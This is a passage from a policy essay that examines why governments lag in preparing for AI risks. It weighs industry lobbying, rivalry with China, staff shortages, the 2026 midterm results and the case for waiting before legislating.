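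The accord contributes to only one of the six items on the list, independent testing. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. In 2023, fifteen companies promised Biden that they would test their products internally and externally before release and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The board committees may be useful, because directors who have read an alarming report can't later claim in court that they didn't know about the risk.

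The signatories did write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". In early October Trump set up a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton to coordinate the government's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). He also asked his council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on the risks.

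### Why preparation lags

According to the incentive argument, industry money is to blame for governments' lack of preparation, and the industry does spend heavily on lobbying. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than two and a half times CAISSI's budget, though much of that concerned other issues, such as children's safety online. Companies that could lose billions from a delayed release have a reason to prefer a voluntary framework to a compulsory one.

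Industry money explains the small budget less well. A testing centre that can't block releases doesn't threaten anyone's profits, and ABC News reports that OpenAI, one of the largest companies, asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. Industry money also doesn't easily explain China's delay in writing an AI law, which has taken more than three years even though Chinese companies can't finance election campaigns against officials who displease them.

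Rivalry with China is a better explanation for the refusal to bind companies. Trump says there is no "second place" in AI, and he told the UN in September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. European officials have a similar worry about falling behind both countries. Governments, like the companies, face a collective action problem. When the Commission's members discussed tougher rules in September, they could not decide whether the rules would be worth the economic cost if nobody else followed.

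A government can compete with a rival and still prepare for AI risks. During the Cold War, fear of the Soviet Union led Americans to build early-warning systems and rehearse for attack. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire wants the United States to regulate AI safety at home while extending its lead over China. Hiring 200 government scientists would not slow OpenAI or Anthropic, and it might help each country check whether the other was keeping an agreement.

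A shortage of experts makes every item on the list harder. *The Cost of Staying Ahead* (City Zero, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies struggled to recruit specialists who could evaluate AI contractors' proposals. Few civil servants can earn even half of Anthropic's entry-level salary. Still, Britain attracted more than 100 technical staff with a budget that would be very small by US federal standards. The American shortage results partly from decisions such as firing a director within days of hiring him.

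Some officials sincerely doubt the danger. Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax", and if he believes that, he has no reason to spend money on reducing them, whatever the companies want. His opinion is also convenient for him, since data centres have helped the economy and the stock market. But disagreement about the danger can't explain all of the inaction. The committee voted unanimously to put CAISSI into law, yet the full House had not voted on it by the autumn.

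The speed of AI progress also makes it hard for governments to prepare. The Commission proposed the AI Act about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, with dangers such as facial recognition in mind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that progress had "rendered obsolete" the advice of a congressional task force that had reported less than two years earlier. McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models had doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 (2 to the power of 5/4) in the five months that one bipartisan bill on safety testing went without a vote.

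Governments can act within weeks once their leaders consider something urgent, so slowness is a poor excuse for a small budget or an unstaffed office. Trump's June order gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

If the argument about short-termism is right, officials who don't face elections should prepare more. The Commission and the Chinese government, which face no direct elections, have the strongest legal powers. But China's leaders wanted such powers for censorship, and the elected British government appears to have spent eight times as much on testing as the elected American one. Election cycles also don't depend on how seriously a president takes AI risk, so they can't explain why Biden required reports and Trump abolished the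 requirement.

Rivalry and industry pressure probably explain most of the missing limits on companies. The government's own shortage of staff and money looks more like a result of low priority. This fits the finding that voters reward relief after a disaster but not the preparations they never notice. City Zero adds that the harm from moving too fast may appear years later, under officials who had little to do with the decision.

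### What the midterm elections changed

The November 2026 elections tested whether industry money could keep politicians from regulating AI. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who later proposed limits on AI's capabilities. Meta put $65 million into groups active in state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

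Donors had provided these sums by February 2026. They are not totals spent by election day, but they give an idea of the imbalance. The largest known gift on the safety side also came from an AI company, so industry money went to both sides.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Kornbluh disagrees, at least in emphasis, and writes that voters made clear they wanted government to step in. Transformer's reading better fits the pre-election polls, in which AI ranked well below voters' main concerns.

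The groups' records are hard to interpret in such a lopsided year. A group that had backed Democrats in close races would look successful even if its advertisements persuaded nobody. Campaign groups also like to support candidates who are going to win anyway, because it improves their record and makes the legislator grateful to them.

Even so, Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. An election can change policy on an issue that few voters had in mind, because the winners take over the committees that decide which bills get a vote. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The industry's poor results may also make legislation more likely. Campaign money gets much of its power from legislators' fear that it will be spent against them, and they should fear it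 less after watching colleagues survive such spending.

Trump remains an obstacle because he can veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress has more control over preparation that depends on money. It could put $100 million for CAISI into a large spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. It could also make company executives testify under oath about incidents.

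### The case for waiting

Some people think governments are right to hold back. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September accord in many ways a positive step because it starts the industry toward setting its own standards, though he thinks other questions remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies also need room to innovate in safety and security. Compulsory approval also does harm when it is slow. If regulators take an extra year to approve a drug that works, some patients die waiting for it, and the same could happen with a medical AI system.

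The philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could easily change how it develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is difficult and expensive.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a law written today has a 40 per cent chance of addressing the real danger, and a law written in a year has an 80 per cent chance. Let q be the share of the danger that falls within that year. If legislators can't correct a bad law later, acting now prevents 40 per cent of the danger, while waiting prevents

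0.8 × (1 − q).

Waiting is better if q is below one half. But if governments can replace the early law after a year, acting now prevents 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q), which is always at least as good as waiting. This calculation leaves out what companies would spend on obeying a bad law before it was replaced.

So the case for waiting depends on how soon the danger might come and how hard laws are to correct. Europe's difficulty in correcting its laws supports waiting, since the Commission has needed years to adjust rules it designed before ChatGPT. Amodei and others who expect extremely powerful systems within a few years would put q much higher than someone who expects them in 2050.

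The argument applies to licences and detailed technical rules, which are hard to undo, but not to hiring scientists, collecting incident reports or rehearsing an emergency. Those steps commit a government to very little and help it learn what a good law would require. Obernolte, for example, wants to override many state AI laws but has also proposed giving CAISI ten times its current budget.
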